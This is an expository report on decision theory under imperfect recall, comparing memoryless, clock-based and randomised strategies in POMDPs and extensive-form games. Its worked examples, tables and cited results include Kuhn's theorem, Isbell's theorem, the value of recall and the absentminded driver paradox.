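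Repetition can widen this gap. In a game from *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?*, Eve and Adam move at the same time, and Eve can't see the state or her own past moves. Her moves come in pairs. If she chooses aa or bb with equal probability for each pair, she reaches her target half the time and returns to the start otherwise, so she eventually reaches the target with probability 1. If she draws each move separately, Adam can choose his probabilities so that she is as likely to fall into a losing state as to reach the target, which limits her probability of reaching it to 1/2. If she has to reach the target infinitely often, the mixed strategy still succeeds with probability 1, but every behaviour strategy fails with probability 1.

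### Seeing the same thing again

The equivalence fails in the other direction for an absentminded player. In another example from the same paper, a player who observes nothing succeeds only by choosing "stay" the first time and "leave" the second time. The player's only deterministic plans are to stay both times or to leave at once. Both fail, so every mixture of them fails too, but a player who tosses a fair coin on each visit succeeds with probability 1/4.

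To see what one recurring observation allows in general, suppose the player sees it n times and chooses L with probability p each time. The draws are independent and p never changes. Any particular sequence with k L's and n − k R's therefore has probability

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The order of the moves doesn't matter, so LLRR is exactly as likely as LRLR. To find the best p, we can take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero, which gives k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p) and hence p = k/n. No memoryless strategy can produce a given sequence with a probability higher than

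(k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If k is 0 or n, this bound is 1, because the player can simply make the same move every time. Otherwise it falls quickly as n grows, although the chance of getting the right number of L's in some order falls much more slowly:

| Visits | L's wanted | Best chance of one given order | Best chance of that number in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
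| 10 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.387 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.246 |

A player with a clock could produce any of these sequences with certainty. Without one, it can control how often it makes each move but not when. If it sees the same observation 1,000 times and plays L with probability 0.3, the share of L's will almost certainly be between 25% and 35%, but the moves will come in random order.

With several observations, we can apply the same reasoning to each one and multiply the results. The product is an upper bound on the probability of any play in which the player sees those observations and makes those moves. If a plant has soaked roots, a memoryless caretaker waters it on the first drooping morning and waits on the second with probability at most 1/4. The caretaker from the first section who remembers yesterday's move does this every time.

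A *general strategy* combines the two kinds of randomness by first drawing a behaviour strategy at random and then drawing each move from it. For a single recurring observation, the player draws p once and uses it on every visit. The probability of a given sequence is then an average of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over different values of p, so it can't exceed the bound either. However, a general strategy can link moves in a way that no single p can. By drawing p = 1 or p = 0 with equal probability, the player plays LL half the time and RR the other half, even though the two visits look the same.

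How the two kinds of strategy compare thus depends on what the player remembers:

| Player | Can a mixed strategy copy every behaviour strategy? | Can a behaviour strategy copy every mixed strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| Full recall | Yes | Yes |
| Clock | Yes | Not in general |
| Memoryless, with an observation that recurs | No | Not in general |

### Randomness in a small memory

Kuhn's theorem also depends on unlimited memory, even when the player can see everything. Main and Randour give the example of a player who tosses a fair coin in every round of an endless game. As a behaviour strategy, this needs no memory. A mixed strategy that copies it must choose at random among infinitely many fixed sequences of moves, and infinitely many of those have no repeating pattern that a finite memory could generate.

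A player with finite memory can randomise in three places: the initial memory state, the choice of move and the memory update. Main and Randour compare all the combinations in games where the players can see the moves. Randomising only the initial memory state, which is the finite-memory version of a mixed strategy, can produce strictly less behaviour than randomising only the moves. Randomising both can produce more than either alone. Random updates alone can produce some behaviour that this combination can't, and vice versa. Random updates together with either of the other two can produce everything that all three can.

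The game with pairs of moves shows how useful random memory updates can be. No mixed strategy with finite memory wins it with probability 1, but a player with four memory states can by choosing a or b at random at the start of each pair and remembering the choice for one more move. A memoryless player has only one memory state, so it can randomise only its moves.

### The shape of long-run behaviour

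Many payoffs depend only on how often the player makes each move in each state, and not on the order. For these payoffs, the question is which state-action frequencies the player can reach. Write f(s, a) for the discounted frequency of making move a in state s, scaled so that all the frequencies add up to 1, and μ(s) for the probability of starting in s. Then for every state s,

Σₐ f(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ α(s | s′, a′) f(s′, a′)

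where the second sum runs over all states s′ and moves a′. The left side is the share of time spent in s. The right side splits this into time due to starting there and time due to arriving from elsewhere. The equations hold for every strategy, with or without memory, because the chance of arriving in s depends only on the previous state and move.

Conversely, suppose non-negative numbers f(s, a) satisfy these equations. Let the player make move a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by Σ f(s, a′), the total for that state. With these probabilities fixed, the equations have only one solution, so the strategy produces the frequencies f(s, a). In an MDP, a memoryless player can therefore reach every discounted frequency that a player with memory can, although the order of events may differ.

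The set of solutions is a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners, like a polygon or a cube. Its corners come from deterministic memoryless strategies, as Müller and Montúfar recount.

For long-run averages, we can set γ = 1, but memory may then make a difference. In the earlier example of the plant that could never return from the garden, a caretaker without a clock could not keep it indoors for half the time on average. Müller and Montúfar exclude such cases by assuming that each strategy leads to a single long-run distribution, wherever play starts.

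### Two states that look the same

Suppose a plant stands on a turntable. Every evening, a caretaker presses button a to make it face the window (position 1) or button b to make it face the room (position 2). The plant's position each evening therefore depends only on the button pressed the evening before. There are two states and two moves, but only one observation, because the caretaker comes after dark and can't see the plant.

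The four long-run frequencies f(1, a), f(1, b), f(2, a) and f(2, b) add up to 1. We can draw them as a point in a tetrahedron, in which each corner puts all the weight on one state and one move. The plant must turn away from the window as often as it turns back, give or take one turn, so f(1, b) = f(2, a). This leaves a triangle inside the tetrahedron. Its three corners correspond to always facing the window, always facing the room, and turning every evening. A caretaker who could see the plant could reach the whole triangle without memory, except for part of one edge. (On that edge, the plant spends time in both positions but almost never turns, which requires a coin toss at the start.)

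In the dark, the caretaker must press a with the same probability in both states:

f(1, a) / [f(1, a) + f(1, b)] = f(2, a) / [f(2, a) + f(2, b)]

Multiplying out and cancelling the term f(1, a) f(2, a) from both sides gives

f(1, a) f(2, b) = f(1, b) f(2, a)

This equation means that the state and the move are statistically independent, as they must be if the caretaker can't see the plant. It describes a saddle-shaped surface inside the tetrahedron. The surface contains four of the tetrahedron's six edges. It touches the other two only at their endpoints, because anywhere in between, the move would reveal the state.

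The surface comes only from what the caretaker can see, and the triangle comes only from how the turntable works. The caretaker can reach the points where the two meet. If the caretaker presses a with probability p, these are

f(1, a) = p², f(1, b) = f(2, a) = p(1 − p), f(2, b) = (1 − p)²

As p goes from 0 to 1, the point moves along a curved arc from "always facing the room" to "always facing the window". Halfway along, at p = 1/2, it is also halfway towards the corner where the plant turns every evening. Several strategies show how the two sides of the equation compare:

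| Strategy | f(1, a) | f(1, b) | f(2, a) | f(2, b) | f(1, a) f(2, b) | f(1, b) f(2, a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New fair coin every evening | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| One fair coin, then always the same button | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Alternate, using a clock | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

This triangle shows Kuhn's distinction. Behaviour strategies form the arc, while mixtures of the two deterministic rules form the straight edge between its ends. General strategies fill the region between the arc and that edge. None of these strategies can take a memoryless caretaker beyond the arc, so on average the plant is turned at most half of the evenings.

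### More states and noisy observations

Müller and Montúfar extend this description to all finite POMDPs in which every strategy visits every state. The achievable frequencies are those that satisfy both the linear equations of the underlying MDP and polynomial constraints that depend only on how states produce observations.

If each state always produces the same observation, all the extra constraints are equations of the kind we found for the turntable. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, count (|S| − |O|)(|A| − 1) of them, where |S|, |O| and |A| are the numbers of states, observations and moves. The office plant has three states, two observations and two moves, so it has one such equation:

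f(dry, water) f(soaked, wait) = f(dry, wait) f(soaked, water)

Moist roots don't appear in it, because no other state looks like them.

Noisy observations may lead to inequalities instead. Suppose a dim lamp lets the caretaker see which way the plant on the turntable faces, but one evening in ten it appears to face the wrong way. Let x be the probability of pressing a when the plant seems to face the window, and y the probability when it seems to face the room. The probability of pressing a is then 0.9x + 0.1y in state 1 and 0.1x + 0.9y in state 2. These two probabilities can now differ, but by at most 0.8. Anderson and Montúfar draw the possible pairs as a parallelogram inside the square of pairs available to a player who sees the state.

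With the lamp, the arc widens into a region of the triangle. The caretaker can get most of the way to the corner by always pressing the button that seems to turn the plant. This works on 90% of evenings.

With discounting, each frequency is a ratio of two polynomials in the strategy's probabilities. Müller and Montúfar show that if the player changes its behaviour at only one observation, these polynomials have degree at most the number of states that can produce that observation. If only one state can produce it, the frequencies move along a straight line as the player shifts from one rule to another. If several states can, the path may bend, because the player must change its behaviour in all of them at once. These bends make the best memoryless strategy harder to compute.

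### What the player can earn from each start

We can also describe a strategy by its *value function*, which lists the expected discounted payoff from each starting state. Anderson and Montúfar work out which value functions a memoryless player can achieve in a POMDP.

Suppose the caretaker in the dark earns a point every evening the plant turns, with γ = 0.9 and no scaling, so that a point every evening is worth 10. If the plant starts in state 1, it turns on the first evening with probability 1 − p. If it starts in state 2, it does so with probability p. On every later evening it turns with probability 2p(1 − p), whatever the starting state. The later evenings have a total weight of 9, so

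V(1) = 1 − p + 18p(1 − p)

V(2) = p + 18p(1 − p)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives V(1) − V(2) = 1 − 2p. We can use this to eliminate p:

V(1) + V(2) = 10 − 9[V(1) − V(2)]²

with V(1) − V(2) between −1 and 1. The achievable value functions thus form a piece of a parabola. It runs from (1, 0) through (5, 5) to (0, 1). A caretaker who could see the plant could achieve every point of the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (10, 10) and (0, 1).

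The straight sides of the quadrilateral are typical of MDPs. According to Anderson and Montúfar, Dadashi and colleagues showed in 2019 that the value functions of a finite MDP form a union of finitely many polytopes. The quadrilateral's corner at (10, 10) is the best point whichever state the plant starts in. The parabola has no such point, since a caretaker in the dark does best with p ≈ 0.47 if the plant starts facing the window and with p ≈ 0.53 if it starts facing the room. The best memoryless strategy can therefore depend on the starting state, even when the player can't observe it.

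To describe the achievable set for any finite POMDP, Anderson and Montúfar start from the equation that a value function must satisfy:

V(s) = Σ β(o | s) π(a | o) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ α(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over observations o and moves a, and the inner one over next states s′. If we know the strategy π, we can solve this equation for V. Anderson and Montúfar instead fix a candidate V and ask whether any π fits it. The part in square brackets is then a number for each state and move, so the equation is linear in the probabilities π(a | o). A memoryless player can achieve V exactly when these linear equations have a solution in which the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1 for each observation.

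The last step is to eliminate π, as we eliminated p in the example. Anderson and Montúfar do this with determinants, which turn the question of whether a solution exists into finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities in V. A set described this way is called *semi-algebraic*. In one of their two-state examples, four curves mark out the whole achievable region.

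## How much can forgetting cost, and does choosing at random help?

The caretaker of the turntable presses a button every evening in the dark, with no memory of the evening before. In 1994, Singh and colleagues used essentially the same problem to show how badly a memoryless player can do. The caretaker now gains a point each evening the plant turns and loses a point each evening it stays put. Button a always leaves the plant facing the window, and button b leaves it facing the room. Pressing the same button two evenings in a row therefore loses a point on the second evening, while switching buttons earns one.

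### The two-state problem

With γ = 0.9 and no scaling, as before, a point every evening is worth 10, of which 1 comes from the first evening and 9 from all the later ones.

A deterministic memoryless caretaker presses the same button every evening. At best, the plant turns on the first evening and never again, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. A caretaker who tosses a fair coin every evening turns the plant half the time on average, so the expected total is 0. One who alternates between the buttons may lose a point on the first evening but gains one on every later evening, for a total of at least −1 + 9 = 8. A caretaker who can see the plant turns it every time and scores 10.

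| Caretaker | Worst start | Best start | Both starts equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same button every evening | −10 | −8 | −9 |
| Fair coin every evening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating buttons | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Sees the plant | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the plant is equally likely to start facing either way, no memoryless rule beats the fair coin. A caretaker who knows which way the plant faces at the start can do better, but only by about 0.03.

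The caretaker who tosses a coin earns 10 points less than the one who sees the plant, and the table shows how much of this loss comes from not seeing. A caretaker who remembers yesterday's button knows which way the plant is facing without looking, and has to guess only on the first evening. That guess loses 1 point on average, so not seeing accounts for 1 of the 10 points and forgetting for the other 9. If γ rises to 0.99, the average loss from the guess is still 1 point, but the loss from forgetting rises to 99.

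Singh and colleagues conclude that hiding the difference between two states can reduce a player's payoff by any amount. They make the loss as large as they like by raising the reward from 1 to R, which multiplies every payoff in the table by R. They also show that the result doesn't depend on a plant that can get stuck. If pressing the same button again has a tiny chance of turning the plant anyway, every strategy visits both states and the payoffs hardly change.

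Most of the loss can also come from not seeing the state, rather than from forgetting. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) gives an example in which the state is a hidden number from 1 to n and the player tries to guess it. A correct guess earns a point and replaces the number with a new random one. A wrong guess loses a point and leaves the number unchanged. If a memoryless player guesses a given number with probability p, finding it takes 1/p guesses on average. The average of 1/p over all n numbers is lowest when the player guesses each with probability 1/n, so at best one guess in n is right. A player with a clock can go through the numbers in order and needs only (n + 1)/2 guesses on average. With ten numbers, the memoryless player is right 10% of the time. The player with a clock is right 18% of the time, which is also the most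 that full recall can achieve, while a player who sees the number is always right.

### When a deterministic strategy is enough

The coin helps in the two-state problem because the caretaker sees the same thing every evening. J. R. Isbell showed in 1957 that without such repetition, that is, when a single player is never absentminded, some deterministic strategy does at least as well as any random one. Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof.

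Take any behaviour strategy and any information set X. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of the moves on the way there. No play passes through X twice, so this product contains at most one probability from X. The expected payoff is therefore

g + Σ π(a | X) gₐ

where gₐ comes from the leaves that follow move a at X, and g comes from the leaves that the player reaches without passing through X. None of these numbers depends on how the player behaves at X. The sum is a weighted average of the gₐ, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the player always makes the move with the largest gₐ, the payoff stays the same or rises. Doing this at each information set in turn, with new values of gₐ each time, leaves a deterministic strategy that is at least as good as the original.

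For example, suppose a player chooses L or R twice, forgets the first choice before making the second, and earns a point if the two match. The player initially plans to choose L with probability 0.3 the first time and 0.6 the second, which gives an expected payoff of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. At the first choice, L is worth 0.6 and R is worth 0.4, so the player switches to always choosing L. At the second choice, L is now worth 1 and R is worth 0, so the player switches to always choosing L there too and earns the point.

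A player with a clock is never absentminded, so in a problem with a fixed number of rounds it never needs to randomise. Mixed strategies can't raise a single player's payoff either, even with absentmindedness. A mixed strategy chooses among deterministic plans, so its expected payoff is an average of theirs and can't be higher than the best of them. (An opponent can change this, as in the matching game of the last section.)

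The converse of Isbell's result also holds. If a player is absentminded, randomising is strictly better for some payoffs. Some play passes through an information set twice, and the player has at least two moves there, so some path to a leaf has the player make one move on the first visit and a different move on the second. Suppose that leaf pays 1 and every other leaf pays 0. No deterministic strategy reaches it, because a deterministic strategy makes the same move on both visits. Any strategy that gives every move a positive probability reaches it some of the time. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example of a driver who must pass one motorway exit and take the next, identical one, the best random strategy earns 4/3 and the best deterministic one earns 1.

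Some absentminded players don't need to randomise. A caretaker with a moisture meter sees the same readings repeatedly, and is as absentminded as the caretaker in the dark. But the readings show the full state, so some deterministic table is optimal, as in any finite MDP with discounting.

### How much randomness does a player need?

A random memoryless strategy has |A| − 1 free probabilities for each observation, where |A| is the number of moves. Montúfar and colleagues show that the player can set many of them to 0 or 1. Let U be the set of ambiguous observations, meaning those that more than one state can produce. Some optimal memoryless strategy is deterministic at all the other observations, so it needs at most

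|U| (|A| − 1)

free probabilities. The result holds for discounted payoffs and, if each strategy settles into a single long-run distribution over states, for long-run averages too.

When only one state can produce an observation, shifting probability from one move to another at that observation moves the state-action frequencies along a straight line. The payoff is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it is highest at one end of the line, where the player uses only one of the two moves. When several states can produce the observation, the path may bend, and the payoff can be highest partway along it, where the player chooses between the two moves at random.

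In an MDP, no observation is ambiguous, so the bound is zero and the optimal strategy is deterministic. In the office plant problem, only drooping leaves are ambiguous and there are two moves, so there is only one probability to choose. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the roots are equally likely to start dry or soaked. One optimal rule is to leave an upright plant alone and water a drooping one with probability about 0.78. On the scale where a point every day is worth 1, this rule earns about 0.36. The best deterministic rule earns 0.24, and the caretaker who remembers yesterday's move earns 0.45.

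The bound can greatly reduce the number of free probabilities in a random strategy. In a maze that Montúfar and colleagues use, a robot has four moves and ten possible observations, so a random strategy has 30 free probabilities. Only two of the observations are ambiguous, so the bound reduces the 30 to 6. But if noisy sensors let every state produce every observation, the bound rules nothing out. A player may still need less randomness than the bound allows. The turntable caretaker with the dim lamp does best by always pressing the button that seems to turn the plant, although both observations are ambiguous.

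No smaller bound of this kind works for every problem. The number-guessing example has one ambiguous observation and n moves, and its optimal strategy uses all n − 1 free probabilities.

When a memoryless player's observation is ambiguous, a move that isn't the best in any of the possible states can be a good choice. Montúfar and colleagues give an example in which two states look alike, and the best move in each is disastrous in the other. A third move brings a moderate loss in both states but leads to a state where every move earns a large reward. A player who could tell the two states apart would never use the third move, but a memoryless player can use it to avoid the risk of disaster.

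### The value of recall

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* measures the cost of forgetting by comparing two versions of the same game tree. The first is the original. The second splits the player's information sets just far enough to give it perfect recall, so the player remembers everything it once knew but learns nothing else. The *value of recall* is the ratio

VoR = (best payoff with perfect recall) / (best payoff without it)

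In one of the paper's examples, a player earns at most 2/3 in the original game and 3/2 with perfect recall, so the value of recall is 9/4. If the player could also see a chance move hidden in the original game, the player would earn 2. The definition excludes this extra gain because it comes from new information rather than from memory.

For a single player who plays optimally, the value of recall is at least 1, since the player can ignore what it remembers. With other players, recall can make everybody worse off, as a later section explains.

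This definition doesn't allow negative payoffs, and the ratio depends on what counts as zero. In the two-state problem, the coin-tossing caretaker had an expected score of 0, so the ratio was undefined. If an evening without a turn scores 0 instead of −1, the caretaker faces the same choices, but tossing a coin now averages 5 points and alternating averages 9.5, so the value of recall is 1.9.

The value of recall also depends on whether we treat a hidden fact as forgotten or never known. Suppose a colleague shows the office caretaker the roots every morning, but the caretaker forgets them before deciding whether to water. The caretaker can do only what it could before, so the best memoryless payoff is the same. But with perfect recall it would now remember the roots, so the value of recall goes up. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* proves that we can turn any hidden fact into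 a forgotten one this way.

### When forgetting costs nothing

In a one-player game, forgetting can lower the best achievable payoff only if the game involves absentmindedness or chance. If it involves neither, the value of recall is exactly 1.

The proof uses the path from the root to the leaf with the highest payoff. There are no chance moves, so the player's moves alone determine the course of play. Without absentmindedness, the path visits each information set at most once, so the player can plan to choose the move at each set that stays on the path. This deterministic plan always reaches the best leaf, so more memory could not improve the payoff.

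The player who had to match its own forgotten choice was in this position. Forgetting the first choice did no harm because the player could work out that choice in advance. Similarly, a player with a clock loses nothing by forgetting if it knows the starting state, the number of rounds is fixed, and neither the observations nor the next states are random.

### Absentmindedness without chance

Suppose a player must choose L n/2 times in a row and then R n/2 times in a row, where n is even. Completing the sequence earns 1 point, and any mistake ends the game with nothing. A player with recall counts its moves and earns the point. A player whose memory is wiped after every move has only one probability to choose, and the last section showed that a fair coin is the best choice. The chance of getting the whole sequence right is then 1 in 2ⁿ:

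| Length of the sequence | Payoff with recall | Best payoff without recall | Value of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 | 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

For a general game without chance moves, take a leaf z and an information set that the path to z visits n times. If the player makes move a on kₐ of these visits, it can imitate the path by choosing a with probability kₐ/n each time. Multiplying over all the information sets that the path visits more than once, and over all the moves made there, gives the probability of reaching z:

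α(z) = Π (kₐ/n)^kₐ

At information sets that the path visits only once, the player can make the required move for certain.

Write u(z) for the payoff at z. A player with recall can always reach the leaf with the highest payoff. A player without recall can earn at least α(z) u(z) by aiming for any leaf z, because no other leaf has a negative payoff. Therefore

VoR ≤ max u(z) / max α(z) u(z)

In the sequence game, both sides equal 2ⁿ.

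The loss is this large because a nearly correct sequence of moves earns nothing. If a mistake didn't end the game and each correct move earned 1/n of a point, a player without recall would expect half a point, however long the sequence, and the value of recall would be 2. The bound would also fall to 2, because a player who always chose L would be certain to reach a leaf worth 1/2.

### Chance without absentmindedness

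Chance can make recall valuable because a player may need to remember a random outcome. Suppose a machine displays one of n codes at random. The player types it in, then has to type it again without seeing it, and earns a point if both entries are correct. A player with recall always earns the point. A player without recall can get the first entry right, but has to use the same rule for the second entry whatever the code was. By Isbell's result, this player loses nothing by choosing one code in advance for the second entry. That code is right with probability 1/n, so the value of recall, the ratio of the two expected payoffs, is n. For a four-digit code, forgetting reduces the expected payoff from 1 to 1/10,000.

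This is the worst possible result for a game with one chance move, n outcomes and no absentmindedness. To see why, take an optimal deterministic plan for the player with recall, which leads to at most one leaf for each outcome. Its expected payoff is the sum over these leaves of each leaf's probability times its payoff. The largest term is at least 1/n of the total. A player without recall can follow the path to that leaf and ignore the other outcomes, so it earns at least 1/n as much as the player with recall.

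If more chance moves can follow, there are more leaves to count. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* defines the *branching factor* β of a chance move as a sum over its outcomes, calculated backwards from the end of the game. An outcome adds 1 if no chance move can follow it, and otherwise adds the largest β among the chance moves that can follow. A deterministic plan can reach at most β leaves after a chance move, so the value of recall is at most the largest β in the game.

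### Both at once

When a game has both chance moves and absentmindedness, the two bounds multiply:

VoR ≤ (largest β) / (smallest α)

This holds for every choice of non-negative payoffs at the leaves. A player without recall can still aim for one leaf, but now reaches it only if both chance and its own random choices lead there.

The bound depends only on the tree, and it can be far above the actual loss from forgetting. Suppose the office plant's roots are equally likely to start dry or soaked, and we count its points over three mornings. The last move comes too late to affect the points, so we leave it out. The first chance move has two outcomes, so β = 2. The caretaker may see a drooping plant twice and need a different move each time, so α = 1/4. The bound is therefore 8.

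A caretaker with recall tries one move on the first morning and the other on the second if the plant still droops. The plant stands upright on exactly one of the next two mornings, so the caretaker earns 1 point. Without recall, a caretaker who waters a drooping plant with probability q earns an average of (1 + 2q − 2q²)/2 points, which reaches its maximum of 3/4 at q = 1/2. The value of recall is therefore only 4/3. Randomising still helps, because always watering or never watering a drooping plant earns an average of only half a point.

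Chance makes the bound especially loose in games where the player forgets little. If a game has thousands of random outcomes and the player remembers all of them, the largest β is in the thousands, but the value of recall is 1. Absentmindedness, by contrast, always involves forgetting. In any tree without chance moves, there are payoffs for which the value of recall equals 1 divided by the smallest α.

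### Losses on benchmark problems

These worst cases come from games designed to make memoryless strategies do badly. Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, argue that such examples have given memoryless strategies an undeservedly bad reputation. They tested 28 problems from a public library of POMDPs that researchers use to compare algorithms. The problems include small mazes, machine maintenance and web advertising, and most have fewer than 20 states.

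For each problem, Cohen and Parmentier looked for the best memoryless strategy over about 20 rounds, with a time limit of one hour. The best payoff with full recall was too hard to compute, so they used an upper bound on it instead. The true losses may therefore be smaller than these:

| Shortfall from the upper bound | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 5 |
| 1% to 10% | 9 |
| 10% to 20% | 6 |
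| 20% to 50% | 4 |
| More than 50% | 4 |

Cohen and Parmentier write that the best memoryless strategy came within 20% of the optimum in 60% of the problems, and van Zuijlen and Antunes repeat this figure. In the detailed results, the share is slightly higher, at 20 of 28 problems, or 71%. A shortfall of at most 20% corresponds to a value of recall of at most 1.25.

The worst result, a shortfall of 122%, was on a problem called "tiger". In the standard version, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and gives a hint about which door is safe, which is right 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Opening a door on the strength of one hint loses 6.5 points on average, so a memoryless player does best to keep listening forever and slowly lose points, which is how the shortfall can exceed 100%. Two hints that agree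 are right 97% of the time, and acting on them earns an average of 6.7 points, but only a player who remembers earlier hints can combine them.

Cohen and Parmentier got their good results with "memoryless" strategies that can use a different table in each round, which this report calls clock strategies. In the two-state problem, a clock raises the average payoff from 0 to 9 out of a possible 10. The benchmark results therefore show only that players with a clock often lose little by forgetting everything else. A player without a clock can do no better and may do much worse.

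### Did choosing at random help?

Cohen and Parmentier solved each of the 28 problems twice, once allowing random strategies and once allowing only deterministic ones. The reported shortfalls differed on only two problems. The larger difference was about 2 percentage points, on a problem where neither calculation finished within the hour. Based on these results, Van Zuijlen and Antunes question how generally random memoryless strategies outperform deterministic ones.

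But this experiment could not have shown an advantage from randomising. The players had a clock and a fixed number of rounds, so they were never absentminded, and Isbell's result guarantees that some deterministic strategy was optimal. Any difference between the two calculations could only come from the software. To find out whether randomising helps, we need to look at players without a clock.

Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a learning algorithm for memoryless players that can choose at random. It starts with some randomized strategy, estimates how well each move does after each observation, and gradually makes the better moves more likely. On the two-state problem, it started by choosing one button 90% of the time, which averages −0.64 per round, and ended close to choosing each button half the time, which averages 0. Any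 deterministic memoryless strategy averages −1.

The algorithm also learned to move around a grid of 11 cells, where the player senses only whether there are walls to its east and west and whether it has reached the goal or a penalty cell. The learned random strategy earned an average of 0.047 per round, about twice the 0.024 of the best deterministic memoryless strategy. An earlier algorithm that used memory had earned 0.12, so randomising closed about a quarter of the gap between the best deterministic memoryless strategy and the algorithm with memory.

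Cohen and Parmentier's benchmark contains a 4 × 3 grid with the same numbers of states, observations and moves as Williams and Singh's. The best clock strategy on it fell at most 26% short of the optimum, while Williams and Singh's player without a clock fell 61% short of the player with memory. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one experiment measured the total over a fixed number of rounds and the other a long-run average, but we would expect a gap in this direction if the clock matters.

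In a more practical test, a dispatcher assigned incoming jobs to three servers. Each server was fastest at one type of job and took 50% longer on the others. The dispatcher saw only the type of the new job. It could not see how busy the servers were or remember where it had sent the previous job. The best deterministic rule sent every job to the server that specialised in it, and placed 87% of jobs successfully. The rest arrived at a full server and were lost. Half of all jobs were of the same type, so their server filled up most often. The learned strategy sent about a quarter of these jobs, chosen at random, to the server for the rarest type. This spread the work across the servers, and 95% of jobs were placed successfully.

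## Is the best memoryless plan still best once play has begun?

So far, we have judged strategies by their expected payoff before the first move, but a player might also reconsider during play. With perfect recall, reconsidering changes nothing, because a plan is optimal exactly when the player never has a reason to abandon it. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that a forgetful player can want to abandon the best plan as soon as play begins, without having learned anything unexpected.

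### The absentminded driver

A driver sitting in a bar plans the trip home. The first motorway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If the driver passes both, the trip ends at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and at the second one the driver won't remember having passed the first.

A driver with recall would pass the first exit, take the second and earn 4. For the absentminded driver, both junctions belong to one information set, so a strategy is a single number p, the probability of continuing. The driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the expected payoff is

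U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Always exiting earns 0, never exiting earns 1, and tossing a fair coin earns 1.25. The slope 4 − 6p is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3. (Randomising can help only because the driver is absentminded, as Isbell's result requires.)

### A change of mind at the junction

Suppose the driver sets out with p = 2/3 and comes to a junction. Over many trips, the driver reaches the first junction every time and the second on two trips in three. Three of every five junctions the driver reaches are therefore first junctions, so it seems reasonable to give probability 0.6 to being at the first.

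The driver now considers a new value of p, for this junction and any later one. At the first junction the new value is worth 4p − 3p², as before. At the second it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. The expected payoff is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. The driver now wants to exit twice as often as planned. But a driver who acts on this at every junction earns U(1/3) = 1, the same as never exiting.

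A driver who had planned from the start to continue with probability 1/3 would also want to change plans, because they would give probability 3/4 to being at the first junction and so prefer to continue with probability 1/2. A driver who had planned on 1/2 would prefer 5/12. The only plan the driver would not want to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which earns about 1.19 on average.

The conflict also arises when the driver doesn't randomise. A driver who plans never to exit thinks they are equally likely to be at either junction, so exiting now seems to be worth 2 and continuing only 1. But if the driver then reasons that they would also have exited at the first junction, this one must be the first, and they should continue. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest here, since a driver may have no means of randomising.

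### What can the driver change?

The calculation that led to 1/3 assumes that the driver will use the new rule at the next junction but used the old rule at the last one, even though they were in exactly the same situation there.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one junction can choose only what to do there, and must take the choice at the other junction as given. Suppose the driver will continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. The two moves then have these values:

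- Exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing is worth 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

Since the moves are equally good, the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

Two other replies reach the same answer. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, recount that Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents, either of whom may be the first to act. If both must use the same rule, the only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3. If they may use different rules, one can always exit and the other always continue, which earns an average of 2. No plan for the original driver can achieve this, because it requires the agents to know which of them they are. Joseph Halpern instead assumed that the driver reviews the plan only at the first junction, where he faces the same problem as in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein find this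 hard to justify, because a driver who wants to change the plan might infer that this is the first opportunity, but a driver who is happy with it has no such evidence.

They are also unpersuaded that the driver controls only the present move. They ask why the driver should treat the present choice as a one-off, unrelated to the next, if identical circumstances will recur. They describe a driver who consults a computer program at each junction and can either accept its advice or replace it with a fixed rule for the rest of the trip, so that the present decision can also bind the next junction. Replacing the advice "continue with probability 2/3" with "continue with probability 1/3" then seems to raise the payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. However, that calculation assumes that the driver accepted the advice at any earlier junction. A driver who replaces the program whenever possible never faces the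 choice a second time, and so can be sure of being at the first junction, where 2/3 is best.

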